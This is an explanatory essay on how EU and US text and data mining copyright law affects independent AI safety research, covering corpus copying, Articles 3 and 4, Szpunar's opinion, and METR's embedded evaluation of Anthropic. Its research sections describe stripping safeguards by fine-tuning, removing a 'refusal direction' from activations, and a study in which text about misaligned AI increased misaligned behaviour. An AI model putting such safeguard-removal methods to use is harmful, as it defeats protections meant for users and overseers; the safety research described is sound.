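# How text and data mining law determines who can do independent research on pretrained models

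## What training a model copies and what the law asks about it

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Several jurisdictions have special copyright rules for TDM because a computer must copy a text to analyse it, and copying a protected text normally requires the rights holder's permission. These rules now affect the development of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the text in a very large collection called its corpus. Most of that text is in copyright, so anyone who wants to pretrain a model needs either permission to copy it or a legal rule that makes permission unnecessary.

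This matters to academics and nonprofits who want to study AI models independently of the companies that sell them. A group that cannot lawfully build a corpus has to work with models others have built, sometimes on terms an AI company sets.

### From web page to finished model

To build a corpus, developers run a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds. Some instead download an existing collection, often from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive held over 250 billion pages when the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Either way, they make their own copy of every page they use. A page that anyone can read for free is usually still in copyright, and the Office warns against treating "publicly available" as a synonym for "authorized".

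The raw text then goes through several rounds of processing. Filters remove duplicates, error messages and low-quality material. Cleaning scripts cut navigation buttons, "read more" prompts and sometimes the author's name, and removing the name may breach a separate US rule against removing copyright information. The team may also merge the result with other collections. Each round can save a new version to disk, so a single article may be in the raw crawl, the cleaned set and the final mix. Some corpora also repeat documents by design. The Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, contains multiple copies of documents from many of its sources.

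Software then tokenises the text by splitting it into short fragments, called tokens, and replacing each with a number from a fixed list. The same list can be used to turn the numbers back into words, so the tokenised corpus is another copy of the text in a different format.

Training begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are random. The team makes another copy of the corpus on fast storage, and the training program feeds it to the network in batches. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

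In US law, whether the batches themselves count as copies depends on how long they stay in memory. One appeals court treated software as copied when it stayed in working memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors with it. Another found no copy where a buffer held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks the answer for AI training will vary with the model, hardware and software, but may matter little because so much copying happens earlier. The question is also open in European law. Ørstavik (2025), in *Development of Large Language Models*, notes that some scholars doubt whether a training run makes copies that copyright law recognises.

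At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's weights. The weights of a model with 7 billion of them take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. They are numbers rather than readable text, and it is disputed whether they nonetheless contain copies of passages the model has memorised. Publishing the weights raises the same dispute, because every download duplicates them. Publishing the corpus is legally clearer, because it gives the public access to the works themselves, which EU law covers with a separate right of making available to the public.

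Deleting the corpus after training does not undo any of this. Ørstavik reaches that conclusion for the EU. The U.S. Copyright Office reaches it for the United States in its discussion of LAION-5B, an image dataset whose developers downloaded images, processed them and then discarded them.

### Why a copy needs permission

The exclusive right under copyright that matters most for training is the reproduction right, the right to authorise or forbid copies. A 2001 EU directive defines it broadly to cover direct and indirect copies, temporary or permanent, by any means and in any form, of all or part of a work. In *Infopaq*, as Ørstavik recounts, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that even eleven words of text could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. By that standard, most web pages with more than a little text will contain something protected.

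The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, touches on how the definition applies to language models. According to the law firm William Fry, the Hungarian court that referred the case asked whether training a model, by tokenising text and learning linguistic patterns, is a form of reproduction. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, took the view that training on works involves reproducing them. An Advocate General's advice does not bind the Court, and this part of it carries less weight than usual. Szpunar regarded the training questions as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the claimant's articles, and he warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional.

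Copyright protects expression, the particular form in which an author puts something, and leaves facts and ideas free. Anyone may read a newspaper report of a flood and repeat the date and the water level, but copying the reporter's paragraphs can infringe copyright. Patterns across many texts, such as how often one word follows another, are also free. The EU's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), confirms in its preamble that mining mere facts or data requires no authorisation under copyright law. But this freedom is hard to use when building a corpus. A person can learn the facts in a printed article without copying it, but a computer has to copy the article first, and the copy contains the expression along with the facts.

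Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, consider this a flaw in the design of EU law. They argue that there is no viable way to use the facts in a protected work without also copying the work, so in practice its protection extends to facts that are not themselves protected. They would have preferred the law to say plainly that extracting facts and data from protected works does not infringe copyright. The criticism has force, but it gives a research group little to rely on, because the EU legislature chose to write exceptions for mining. On Margoni and Kretschmer's own reading, that choice reserves to rightholders whatever falls outside the exceptions.

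A team that needs permission can get it from the rightholder or from the legislature. Permission from the rightholder is a licence. The parties negotiate its price and terms, and the rightholder may refuse. Some authors, such as Wikipedia's contributors, license their work to everyone in advance. But a general crawl mixes material from a vast number of sites, and a nonprofit would have to trace, persuade and perhaps pay the owner of each. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that some participants in the US debate think licensing at the necessary volume is impracticable even for developers of cutting-edge systems.

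An exception is permission granted by the legislature, and it applies whether or not the rightholder agrees. The preamble to the European Union's directive says that member states should not provide compensation to rightholders for mining under its exceptions. A team that fails to meet any of an exception's conditions needs a licence. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, which courts read strictly. US law has specific exceptions too, but it also has fair use, an open-ended defence that courts apply case by case.

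### Exceptions written for journal articles

TDM exceptions arose because researchers could not keep up with everything published in their fields. Margoni and Kretschmer cite an estimate of over 1.5 million new scholarly articles a year. Software could search that literature for connections nobody had noticed. Universities already paid for the journals, but the subscription terms could exclude mining, and the older European exceptions for research were optional for member states and poorly suited to digital methods. The preamble to the European Union's directive cites both problems as reasons to legislate, along with the fear that Europe would fall behind as a place to do research. Japan's exception, which covered mining for any purpose, was by then about a decade old.

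The EU's legislative process began in 2016 and ended in April 2019 (European IP Helpdesk, *New Directive on Copyright and Related Rights in the Digital Single Market*), more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission's impact assessment covered publishers who wanted to license their databases for mining and researchers who wanted to mine them. Margoni and Kretschmer found that the assessment largely left out the wider consequences for technology and culture, although they think the directive's definition of mining is broad enough to cover most of machine learning. Article 3, the research exception, addresses the researchers' problem. Article 4, the general TDM exception, was a "last minute addition", according to Margoni and Kretschmer. Its stated purpose is to give legal certainty to businesses and public bodies that also mine data, and to encourage private-sector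 innovation.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Access | The user must have lawful access to the work | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Rightholder's objection | No opt-out, though rightholders may protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases | Rightholders may opt out; for online content, by machine-readable means |
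| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | No rule against them |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for scientific research, including the verification of results, with appropriate security | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |

Both articles also provide exceptions to the separate EU rights of database makers and press publishers, but not to the right of making available to the public. Margoni and Kretschmer conclude that the legal status of communicating research results remains unclear. Ørstavik similarly objects that the exceptions cover only the training phase, even though publicly funded research institutions have a duty to disseminate what they produce.

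### The two-model study

Suppose a nonprofit wants to test whether leaving dangerous material out of a training corpus makes a model safer. It trains two models, each with 7 billion parameters (weights), on web text. The two corpora are identical except that one lacks documents on a hazardous subject, such as the production of chemical weapons. The filtering has worked if the model trained without those documents performs much worse on that subject but as well as the other model on everything else. The nonprofit wants to publish the weights, the checkpoints and the corpus so that others can check the result and build on it.

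The study involves every kind of copy described above. Even training the filtered model requires copying the hazardous documents, because the team must have them on disk before its software can identify them.

In the EU, Articles 3 and 4 cover only text and data mining, so the first legal question is whether training a model counts as mining. If it does, the next question is who is copying and why. A body that meets the definition of a research organisation and copies for scientific research can use Article 3 and disregard opt-outs. A body may fail that definition if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. It would then have to rely on Article 4 and remove every page whose rightholder has validly objected.

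Under either article, the team must also show that it had lawful access to what it copied. The preamble to the European Union's directive treats freely available online content as lawfully accessible, which helps with most of a web crawl. Paywalled material would need a subscription or some other lawful route. The hardest part for this project may come after training, when an outside group that wants to repeat the experiment needs the corpus too. Article 3 lets a research organisation store its copies securely to verify results, but that right does not extend to distributing them.

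All this assumes that EU law applies. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens governs it, wherever the author or the copier comes from. If the nonprofit rents machines in Virginia and does its downloading, cleaning and training there, US law governs those copies. If an engineer in Paris then pulls part of the corpus onto a laptop to debug the filter, French law governs that copy. Szpunar treats as a separate question whether EU law can protect against training outside the Union. Borders also matter inside the EU, because a directive takes effect through national statutes, which can differ. The EU directive avoids this problem for online teaching by treating the use as occurring only in the member state where the school has its seat. Articles 3 and 4 contain no such rule, so a consortium with a crawler in Ireland, a supercomputer in Finland and analysts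 in Germany may have to satisfy three national versions of the same exception.

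## Which safety research requires training a model, and which can rely on access to existing ones

Copyright directly limits a research group only when the group has to copy protected text, and much AI safety research involves very little copying. For example, a team can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice by sending it questions and checking its answers. Evaluation researchers measure what models can do and how they behave, interpretability researchers study the computations inside them, and alignment researchers look for ways to make them act as their developers and users intend. In each field, researchers can answer some questions by prompting an existing model, but others require training a new one, which involves far more copying.

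A university group that takes no money from AI companies still depends on one if it can only send questions to that company's model. The company decides which version the group can study, how much to charge and when to withdraw the model.

### Six levels of access

| What the researcher controls | What the researcher can do | A question this can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | How often does the model help with a dangerous request? |
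| Internal activations | Read or alter the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text | Which part of the computation leads to a refusal? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the finished model further on chosen examples | Does the model still have knowledge that it normally withholds? |
| Weights | Run, inspect and modify the model on their own machines, indefinitely | How easily could someone who downloads the model strip out its safeguards? |
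| Training data | Search the corpus | Did the model's answer appear in a document it was trained on? |
| The whole training run | Change the corpus or the method and train again | Would the model behave differently without certain documents? |

Anyone who has a model's weights can read its activations and fine-tune it. A company can offer either kind of access without releasing the weights, for example by letting customers upload examples and pay to use the fine-tuned model. Most open-weight models are released without their training data.

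Most evaluation requires only sending prompts to a model. The main exception is testing for hidden abilities. A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it, and a short round of fine-tuning can reveal that ability. An evaluator who can only send prompts may therefore underestimate the danger.

Interpretability research requires at least a model's activations, which researchers usually get by downloading an open-weight model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the activations produced by harmful and harmless instructions and found one consistent difference. Removing this difference from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The team did not need to know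 what the models had been trained on.

Alignment research appears throughout the table. Researchers can use an existing model and some examples to test whether a new fine-tuning method makes the model more honest, but they need control of the training corpus to find out whether the corpus caused the model's dishonesty.

The last two rows raise different copyright issues from the rest. Someone who queries or inspects a model relies on copying its developer has already done. Fine-tuning copies the training examples, but researchers often write or generate those themselves. Searching a corpus requires somebody to keep a copy of it, and a new pretraining run requires the researcher to assemble a corpus.

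### Tracing behaviour back to the corpus

For several years few outsiders could study the link between a language model and its training data, because the developers of the best-known models published neither the data nor the intermediate checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues (2023) built Pythia to make this research possible. Their organisation, the nonprofit EleutherAI, trained sixteen models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters on the Pile, or on a version of it without duplicates. Models trained on the same version received the text in the same order, and the team released 154 checkpoints of each. A researcher could therefore look up what text a model had processed by a given point in training and test what it could do just before and after.

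The team also used the suite to run an experiment in which they returned to a late checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and trained again from there. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests than the originals, and the changed text had to be the cause because nothing else was different.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has since released larger fully open models under the name OLMo. Its 2025 tool OLMoTrace finds, within seconds, parts of an OLMo model's output that appear word for word in the training data. This helps researchers tell whether an answer is new or repeated from that data. OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match doesn't prove the matching document caused the output, since the model might have produced the same sentence after training only on many paraphrases of it. Testing whether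 the document was the cause would require removing it and training the model again.

### Removing text and adding it

Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have already run an experiment much like the two-model study. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of open-weight models. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. The team suspected that a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be much harder to retrain for harmful use.

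*Deep Ignorance* describes several models pretrained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of the Pythia models. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. For the filtered models, software checked every document against a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed any document containing two or more of these terms, 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used a trained classifier in the second phase to keep harmless biology, and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. The filtered models trained on part of their text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

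The team measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model is never shown the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not decline.

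Then the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces in a finished model. It worked about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge.

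A group with access only to finished models could not have found this. It could have suppressed the knowledge in an open-weight model and compared the result with the original, but a model with suppressed knowledge differs from one that never learned it in the property the study set out to measure. Comparing models from different developers would not have worked either, because they differ in size, method and many other features of their data. The team also could not have relied on what companies publish. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it or how well it worked.

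Filtering also had limits. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models readily used it, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking helped against this and worked well alongside filtering, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. Mixing deliberately false biology into the corpus did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

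Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text to the corpus instead. Much of the discussion of AI on the web is about machines that deceive or turn on people, and the researchers wanted to know whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

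A group without a corpus could test part of this idea by continuing to train an open-weight model on the added documents. But the model would already have absorbed whatever its developer's crawl contained about AI, and the group could neither measure nor remove that. Synthetic documents also solve only a small part of the copyright problem, because they made up only part of the corpus and the ordinary text in the rest still needed a source.

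### The case that existing models are enough

Even so, most interpretability research uses downloaded weights, because open-weight models are much larger and more capable than anything a nonprofit could train. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed models. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deceiving an overseer or recognising a test, require a fairly capable model, so findings about small models may not apply to larger ones.

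Both experiments are open to this objection. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public biology test and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments, rather than trying to compete with the best models of that size. It skipped the training that would have made the models fluent chatbots or agents, and its questions measured factual knowledge, which is far from the ability to build a weapon. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in its corpus, and experiments at 7 billion parameters cannot rule that out.

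Sharing also reduces the number of groups that need to train models. EleutherAI and its partners released their models, data and code, as did Tice and colleagues. Someone who wants to know how filtering training data changes a network's internals can download a filtered and an unfiltered model and compare them, without crawling the web or using a supercomputer. The field may need only a handful of organisations that can train models for research, provided they publish what they make.

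This is a strong reason to think the field needs little pretraining, but a weaker reason to think the right to pretrain matters little, because someone had to assemble a corpus for each of those shared models. A released pair of models is also useful only for the questions its makers had in mind, so a researcher who wants to study cyberattacks rather than biology, or a filter that removes less, needs a new pretraining run. If copyright law stopped the few suppliers of fully open models, everyone who relies on those models would lose them, including researchers who never copy a web page themselves.

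If a behaviour appears only at the scale of frontier models, open-weight models are not enough to study it. Researchers need access to the frontier models, and the companies that own those models set the terms.

### Access on a company's terms

Most outsiders access frontier models through an ordinary account. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free credits to query their models, which lowers the cost but leaves the researcher at the first level of access in the table. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to bypass its safety measures or to use its models' output to develop competing models. An evaluator testing whether the safety measures work may have to bypass them, and risks losing the account.

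*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, with independent bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualifies. These promises would make it safer to do research by querying models, but they would not oblige a company to show anyone its weights or training corpus.

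A few evaluators get much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, now had a team working at the company with "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

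These terms are better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to block publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A pilot exercise earlier in the year went further, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that it had based no important conclusion on redacted information, with exceptions noted in the report.

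METR's largest investigation of this kind shows that a company can reveal much more to an insider than may reach anyone else. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wanted to establish how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to this. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on this inside the company, and it conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR says the data it received included measurements from pretraining, the computing power used in different areas of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). No university could have obtained any of this by training its own model.

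METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought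 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind the main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say where the gaps were, and acknowledged that they left the public more dependent on its judgement than would be ideal.

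According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could show rivals how to speed up. The second reason deserves some weight, since safety researchers fear a faster race between developers. It also means that a company may be least willing to publish the most informative evidence about its progress.

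Anthropic influenced the scope of METR's work as well as the published text. It could decline individual requests for information. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the project. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

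Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. METR's record is evidence against the idea that such ties keep it quiet. In a review published in May, METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic and still announced that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The point about revocable access is harder to answer. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5.1 and the institute as the AI Security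 Institute, which had worked with the company before. A university department has little leverage to obtain access that a company can refuse to a national government's evaluators.

Law could guarantee evaluators access to existing models. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. But even guaranteed access would not ensure that others could repeat the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

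For the nonprofit in the two-model study, an arrangement like METR's would be a poor substitute for its own training run. METR worked from records and interviews, which suits a question about how a company is developing its models. The nonprofit needs to train two models on corpora that differ in one respect and publish the results. The study would be of little use to other researchers unless they could see the training information, which Anthropic names as an example of what it cannot share publicly.

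## Whether training a model counts as text and data mining

Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's copyright directive use the same definition of text and data mining. If training a model does not meet that definition, the nonprofit in the two-model study would need a licence for almost every page it copies, unless a member state's older research exception covered the copying.

### The words of the definition

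Article 2(2), which Szpunar quotes at the start of his opinion, defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text ..." to generate information that "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". The argument that training is mining is that it meets each part of this definition.

Training is plainly automated. Nobody reads the corpus, and a program adjusts the weights by a fixed rule.

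Training a model is also a way of analysing text, as a very small example shows. Suppose a model predicts each word only from the word before it. Training adjusts its probabilities to minimise the average of −log p(next word | previous word) over the corpus, which is lowest when every predicted probability equals the frequency in the corpus. If "heavy" appears 1,000 times and "rain" follows it 120 times, the trained model gives "rain" a probability of 0.12 after "heavy". Few people would deny that a table of such frequencies is an analysis of the corpus. Training a model with 7 billion weights minimises the same kind of average, but the model uses thousands of earlier tokens for each prediction and stores the results of training in its weights instead of a table.

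The result is also a kind of information listed in the directive, since the figure of 0.12 describes a correlation between two words. The definition doesn't require the information to be readable by a person. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) similarly describes training as encoding statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression. Bonadio infers that training as such is not reproduction, a conclusion Szpunar rejects. But Bonadio also argues, as a fallback, that Article 4 would permit any copying involved unless the rightholder had validly opted out. The statistical description supports that argument even if training does make copies.

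The words "aimed at" leave more room for doubt, because a company trains a chatbot to sell it, not to learn how often "rain" follows "heavy". But the definition refers to the aim of the technique, not the company's business plan. A drug company that searches journals for links between genes and diseases is mining them, even though it ultimately wants a drug.

Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, claims "broad agreement" that Article 4 applies to AI training. It cites the Hamburg case *Kneschke v LAION*, in which a photographer sued the makers of the LAION image dataset. That case concerned assembling a dataset for others to train on, so it bears more directly on the copying done before training than on training itself. Bitkom also has an interest in the answer, and several scholars disagree with it. Singapore avoided much of this argument by including the improvement of computer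 programs in its own definition.

### Expression and foresight

Legislators had in mind mining in which software analyses, for example, a million articles to find that a gene is linked to a disease, after which the sentences are no longer needed. A language model, however, is trained on sentences to learn how to write them, so critics say that training exploits the expression in a text, which copyright protects, and not merely the information. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, which analyses the questions the Hungarian court referred in *Like Company v Google*, disputes that the text and data mining exception applies to generative uses.

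The difference is real, but the definition does not clearly draw it, since all mining of protected text copies expression. Much of what a model learns about expression is also general. For example, it learns that English adjectives usually come before their nouns, which is information about English texts that no author owns. The objection is stronger where a model can repeat a particular author's paragraph, because a single paragraph is not a pattern across texts. Such repetition also raises the separate dispute over whether the finished model is itself a copy.

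One objection is that the legislature never considered generative AI. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of independent copyright scholars, wrote that legislators could not fully have anticipated it when they adopted the exceptions. The timing supports this: EU negotiators agreed on the directive on 13 February 2019, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages that could write several plausible paragraphs. The Society still accepted that the exceptions could cover "some operations" of training.

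But legislators often choose broad words because they can't foresee every invention, and here they chose "any automated analytical technique". The directive's preamble also lists the development of new applications and technologies among the purposes of mining. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. This duty would have little point if Article 4 never applied to training. It is good evidence that the legislature in 2024 understood the exception to cover at least some training, though the Act did not amend the 2019 definition.

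### The three-step test

Even if training fits the definition, critics can argue that international law does not allow an exception for it. Copyright treaties let countries make exceptions but limit them with the three-step test, which was added to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, in 1967. An exception must meet all three conditions: it applies only in certain special cases, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and does not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The EU directive applies the same test to its mining exceptions.

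Copyright exceptions sometimes fail legal challenges. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against a US exemption that let bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel did not accept that the exemption was a special case, because it covered most such businesses in the country, and found that it deprived composers of income they would normally have earned.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* presents the argument that the test could prevent AI trainers from using the exceptions at all. The argument relies on the theory of market dilution, which the article takes from a US decision, *Kadrey v Meta*. Copying a novel for analysis does not by itself take readers from the novelist, but training produces a system that can write other novels. Cheap machine-written fiction could then draw readers away even if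 none of it copies an existing book.

Lost licence fees are another possible harm. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that a market for training data already exists, and that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* indicates the price. The settlement is weak evidence of that price because it resolved claims over pirated books and did not establish what a licence to train on lawfully obtained books would cost.

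Another problem with relying on lost fees is that every exception removes the need for a licence. If all potential licence income counted as normal exploitation, no exception would pass the test. To conflict with normal exploitation, an exception has to harm a market that it ought to leave alone. Article 4 preserves such a market, because publishers who opt out can still sell licences.

Concerns about market dilution can't be answered this way, but how much they matter depends on whether a court applies the test to the exception as a whole or to the particular use. Under the first approach, the nonprofit in the two-model study is in the same position as the largest AI companies. It has a much better case under the second, because two 7-billion-parameter models built to measure the effect of a filter are unlikely to take readers from newspapers or novelists. Publishing the weights weakens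 that case somewhat, since other people could adapt the models for commercial writing.

### Szpunar's answer

Advocate General Szpunar considered whether training a model counts as text and data mining in a case brought by Like Company, which runs a news site about Lake Balaton. The company complained that Gemini had summarised its article on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in its articles. It relied on the separate right of press publishers, which covers only online uses of their publications.

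This gave Szpunar a second reason to call the training questions hypothetical, besides the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles. He reasoned that training is not an online use of a press publication, and he advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that he answered them anyway for the sake of completeness. In his view, the general TDM exception as a rule permits the use of protected works to train a large language model.

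According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect valid opt-outs. Szpunar points to the training data summary that the AI Act requires providers of large models to publish, which can help rightholders check whether developers have respected their opt-outs.

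Szpunar based this reading on the wording, context and purpose of the exception. He concluded that the three-step test did not require a narrower reading because, in his view, the exception concerns a special case, and training under it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudices rightholders.

Szpunar reached this conclusion while accepting that publishers lose money. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the market claims on which his opinion rests, including that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also holds that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. That is an answer to market dilution, because a machine-generated novel that copies nobody's expression is a competitor, however cheaply it was produced.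 He also expects individual licensing to involve considerable transaction costs. For a crawl of millions of websites, those costs could exceed the value of most of the licences, in which case few of the lost licence sales would have taken place anyway.

Schrepel, who approaches the opinion from competition economics, objects that little evidence supports such claims. By his count, 34 of the opinion's points make claims about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. The rest rely on sources such as legal scholarship, US rulings, press articles and company blog posts. None cites a measurement of traffic, prices or substitution, apart from one disputed statistic about web searches. Szpunar also cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

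Szpunar believes his approach leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots that retrieve news while answering a question need their articles. Schrepel mainly disputes this claim, arguing that Google uses the same bots to collect articles for its chatbots and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them risks losing most of its readers, while Google can turn to another publisher. Szpunar acknowledges elsewhere in the opinion that blocking these bots may affect a site's place in search results.

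This criticism weakens Szpunar's case on the three-step test, where "normal exploitation" and "unreasonable prejudice" depend partly on facts about markets, but it does not affect his reading of the definition. Schrepel accepts that several of the premises are standard and that lacking a source does not make them wrong, so the criticism shows that evidence is missing, not that the result is wrong. Szpunar's case on the test also has little force against a nonprofit, because a publisher can block a research crawler without losing visitors from Google.

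The opinion does not bind the Court, which was still deliberating in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The Court often follows its Advocates General, but if it follows Szpunar completely, it will declare the training questions inadmissible without answering them. National courts could then draw on his reasoning, but they would have no ruling from the Court until someone brings another case and can show that their works were in a corpus.

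The Hungarian court also asked only about Article 4. Szpunar's reading of the definition should also apply to Article 3, which uses the same one. His conclusion on the three-step test may be harder to apply there, because Article 3 does not let rightholders opt out to protect their licensing income. A court would have to justify the Article 3 exception on other grounds, most obviously the limits on who may use it and for what purpose.

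### Italy's statute

Italy legislated before the Court had ruled. Its AI statute, Law 132 of 2025, added an article to the Italian copyright act on text and data mining "through" AI models and systems, including generative ones. The article permits copying for this purpose from works that a person can lawfully access, if the copying complies with the Italian versions of Articles 3 and 4. It therefore creates no separate exception for AI. An Italian university that trains a model has to meet the same conditions as before, and a company still has to respect opt-outs.

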